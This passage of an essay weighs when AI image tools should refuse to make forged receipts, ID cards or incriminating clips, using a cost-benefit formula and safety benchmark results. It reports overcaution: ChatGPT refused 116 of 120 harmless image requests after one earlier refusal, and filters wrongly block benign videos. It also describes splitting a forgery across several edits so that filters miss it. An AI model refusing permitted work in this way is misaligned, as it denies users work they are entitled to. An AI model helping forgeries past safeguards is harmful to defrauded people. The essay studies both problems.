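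The film-maker needs a realistic clip without a visible mark. If the shop and people are invented, the clip poses no risk to anyone in particular, but somebody could still repost it as news. A cautious developer might put a visible mark on drafts and remove it for verified production companies, which would disadvantage students and amateurs. Filters already interfere with this kind of work. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026), an evaluation of AI tools for designing interactive stories, lists "overzealous safety filters" among the limitations. In OpenAI's tests of Sora 2, the output check wrongly blocked 3% of harmless videos in the violence category.

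The clip of the neighbour is the clearest case for refusal. It would incriminate a real person and would serve no honest purpose, even with a label. If the user says the theft really happened, the model can help him write down what he saw for the police, but should not create a picture of it. Reasonable people disagree more about similar cases, such as a clip of a consenting friend or a satirical clip of a famous executive.

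An identity card from an invented country, with "SPECIMEN" across the portrait, is enough for a design exercise or a novel's website. It is less useful for training bank staff, who need to know what genuine cards look like, but the model can direct them to samples published by the issuer. Researchers who build forgery detectors have a stronger case for realistic copies because they have so few genuine cards to work with. OpenAI can grant approved partners exceptions to some of its rules, which would suit these researchers better than having the model rely on a user's unverified claim to be a researcher.

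### When refusal is worth its cost

A simple comparison shows why the answer changes with the format. Let *p* be the share of requests that lead to misuse, and *H* the harm from each misuse. Let *d* be the share of misusers whom a refusal actually stops, since the rest find another tool. Let *C* be the cost to each honest user, including the time spent looking for an alternative. Refusal is worthwhile when

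*p* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

The table's figures for 1,000 requests of each type are invented, except for $100, which is close to the average amount on the AI-generated receipts AppZen counted. The table also assumes that four in five misusers would get their image elsewhere.

| Response | Misuse share | Harm from each misuse | Harm prevented | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all receipts | 2% | $100 | $400 (4 misusers stopped) | $1,960 (980 people at $2) |
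| Put a visible mark on all receipts | 2% | $100 | $400, if nobody removes the mark | $196 (98 people who need a clean copy, at $2) |
| Refuse copies of real identity cards | 30% | $2,000 | $120,000 (60 misusers stopped) | $3,500 (700 people at $5) |

Refusing all receipt requests costs almost five times as much as it saves. It would break even if about 9% of the requests led to misuse. The result depends just as much on whether misusers can turn to other tools. If none of them could, refusal would prevent $2,000 of harm at the original 2% misuse rate and would just be worth it. Refusal by one developer therefore prevents less harm than refusal by all of them.

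The marked receipt does better because it inconveniences few honest users. But if two of the four people it would have stopped remove the mark, it prevents only $200 of harm at a cost of $196.

Nobody has published a reliable value for *p*. Surveys cover what people have done, and fraud counts cover only the fakes that somebody caught, so neither gives the share of receipt requests that are honest. For identity cards, the harm is large enough that the answer would be the same even if only 2% of requests led to misuse. The calculation also adds up losses that fall on different people. Some readers will reject it for the neighbour's clip, because it would let many users' amusement outweigh the damage to one person's reputation.

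### Requests made in several steps

A user may build up the final image over several requests. They could start with a receipt from an invented café and later ask to replace its name with that of a real restaurant. The last instruction might contain only a name, so a filter that read it alone would not flag it. Similarly, a request to add a dent means something different when the user has uploaded a photograph of a real car with a legible number plate.

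UniSAFE tested this by keeping the intended harmful result the same and varying how the user asked for it. The 6,802 test cases included single descriptions, edits to one picture, combinations of several pictures, and edits over several rounds. Three AI models judged the outputs, and their ratings closely matched those of human reviewers on a sample. The table shows how often the outputs were harmful.

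| Model | Single description | Edit to one picture | Combined pictures | Several rounds of editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-Image (open) | 73.1% | 57.4% | Not supported | 53.9% |
| OmniGen2 (open) | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% |

Both commercial models did worse over several rounds than with a single description. The open models showed the opposite pattern, but this may not mean that their safeguards improved during a conversation. Lee and colleagues warn that a model can score low because it fails to follow instructions. A model that loses track of an edit will not complete a harmful picture.

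GPT-5 was much safer with text, producing harmful answers in 5.5% to 12.7% of cases. The image rates combine violence, sexual content, illegal activity and other harms, so they do not measure how often each model would forge a document. The commercial models date from 2025 and have successors.

OpenAI's current safeguards check the uploaded picture and the instruction together before Images 2.5 makes an edit, and another check examines the result. The check of the result might detect a real restaurant's name, but it could not detect that a receipt's total had been raised unless it also compared the result with the upload. Wu and colleagues recommend testing whole editing sequences for this reason, but the published results do not separate long editing conversations from single requests.

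Remembering earlier requests can also go wrong. *The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026) reports 40 conversations with ChatGPT, all run by hand on 14 November 2025. In 30 of them, DeVilling uploaded a watermarked photograph of a house for sale and asked ChatGPT to remove the text. ChatGPT refused, and refused again when DeVilling asked for a new picture of the room that did not copy the original. DeVilling then asked for four unrelated images, including a coffee cup on a wooden table.

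ChatGPT refused 116 of these 120 harmless requests. It refused to make the image of a coffee cup in all 30 conversations, but still wrote computer code whenever DeVilling asked. In the ten comparison conversations, which began with the harmless requests, it produced all 40 images.

The difference is too large to be chance, but its cause is less certain. The comparison conversations had no uploaded photograph, so the upload could have caused some of the refusals. The study also tested only one interface on one day, and OpenAI may have changed it since. Still, the result shows how a conversation-wide block can fail. It stopped an honest user from getting an image of a coffee cup, while anyone with a harmful aim could have opened a new conversation.

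A better check would take into account the relevant details of earlier requests. After refusing to imitate the lost restaurant receipt, a model should be wary if the user asks for an "invented" receipt with the same name and total, but it has no reason to refuse a picture of a kitchen. Even this check can't follow the image once the user downloads it and continues in another company's editor.

### What open-weight models leave to the recipient

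None of these safeguards applies to someone who runs an open-weight model at home. A court can still punish fraud, but only after someone discovers the fake.

A refusal by a hosted service can still help, because many people who might fake one lunch receipt will not install a model to do it. The *d* in the comparison is therefore probably above zero for casual misuse and close to zero for organised forgers. Employers cannot tell from a receipt which kind of person made it, so they need the same card records whatever policy OpenAI or Google adopts.

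Companies can make such checks more easily than private individuals. The writer for The Atlantic also made a fake cheque and a fake wire-transfer alert from the bank Chase. A Chase spokesperson told the writer that AI companies should help stop such crimes "at the source" and that the bank had its own safeguards. Chase can look up a transfer in its ledger, but a customer who receives the fake alert has only the picture and perhaps a link. To check it, she can ignore the link and call the number on the back of her bank card.
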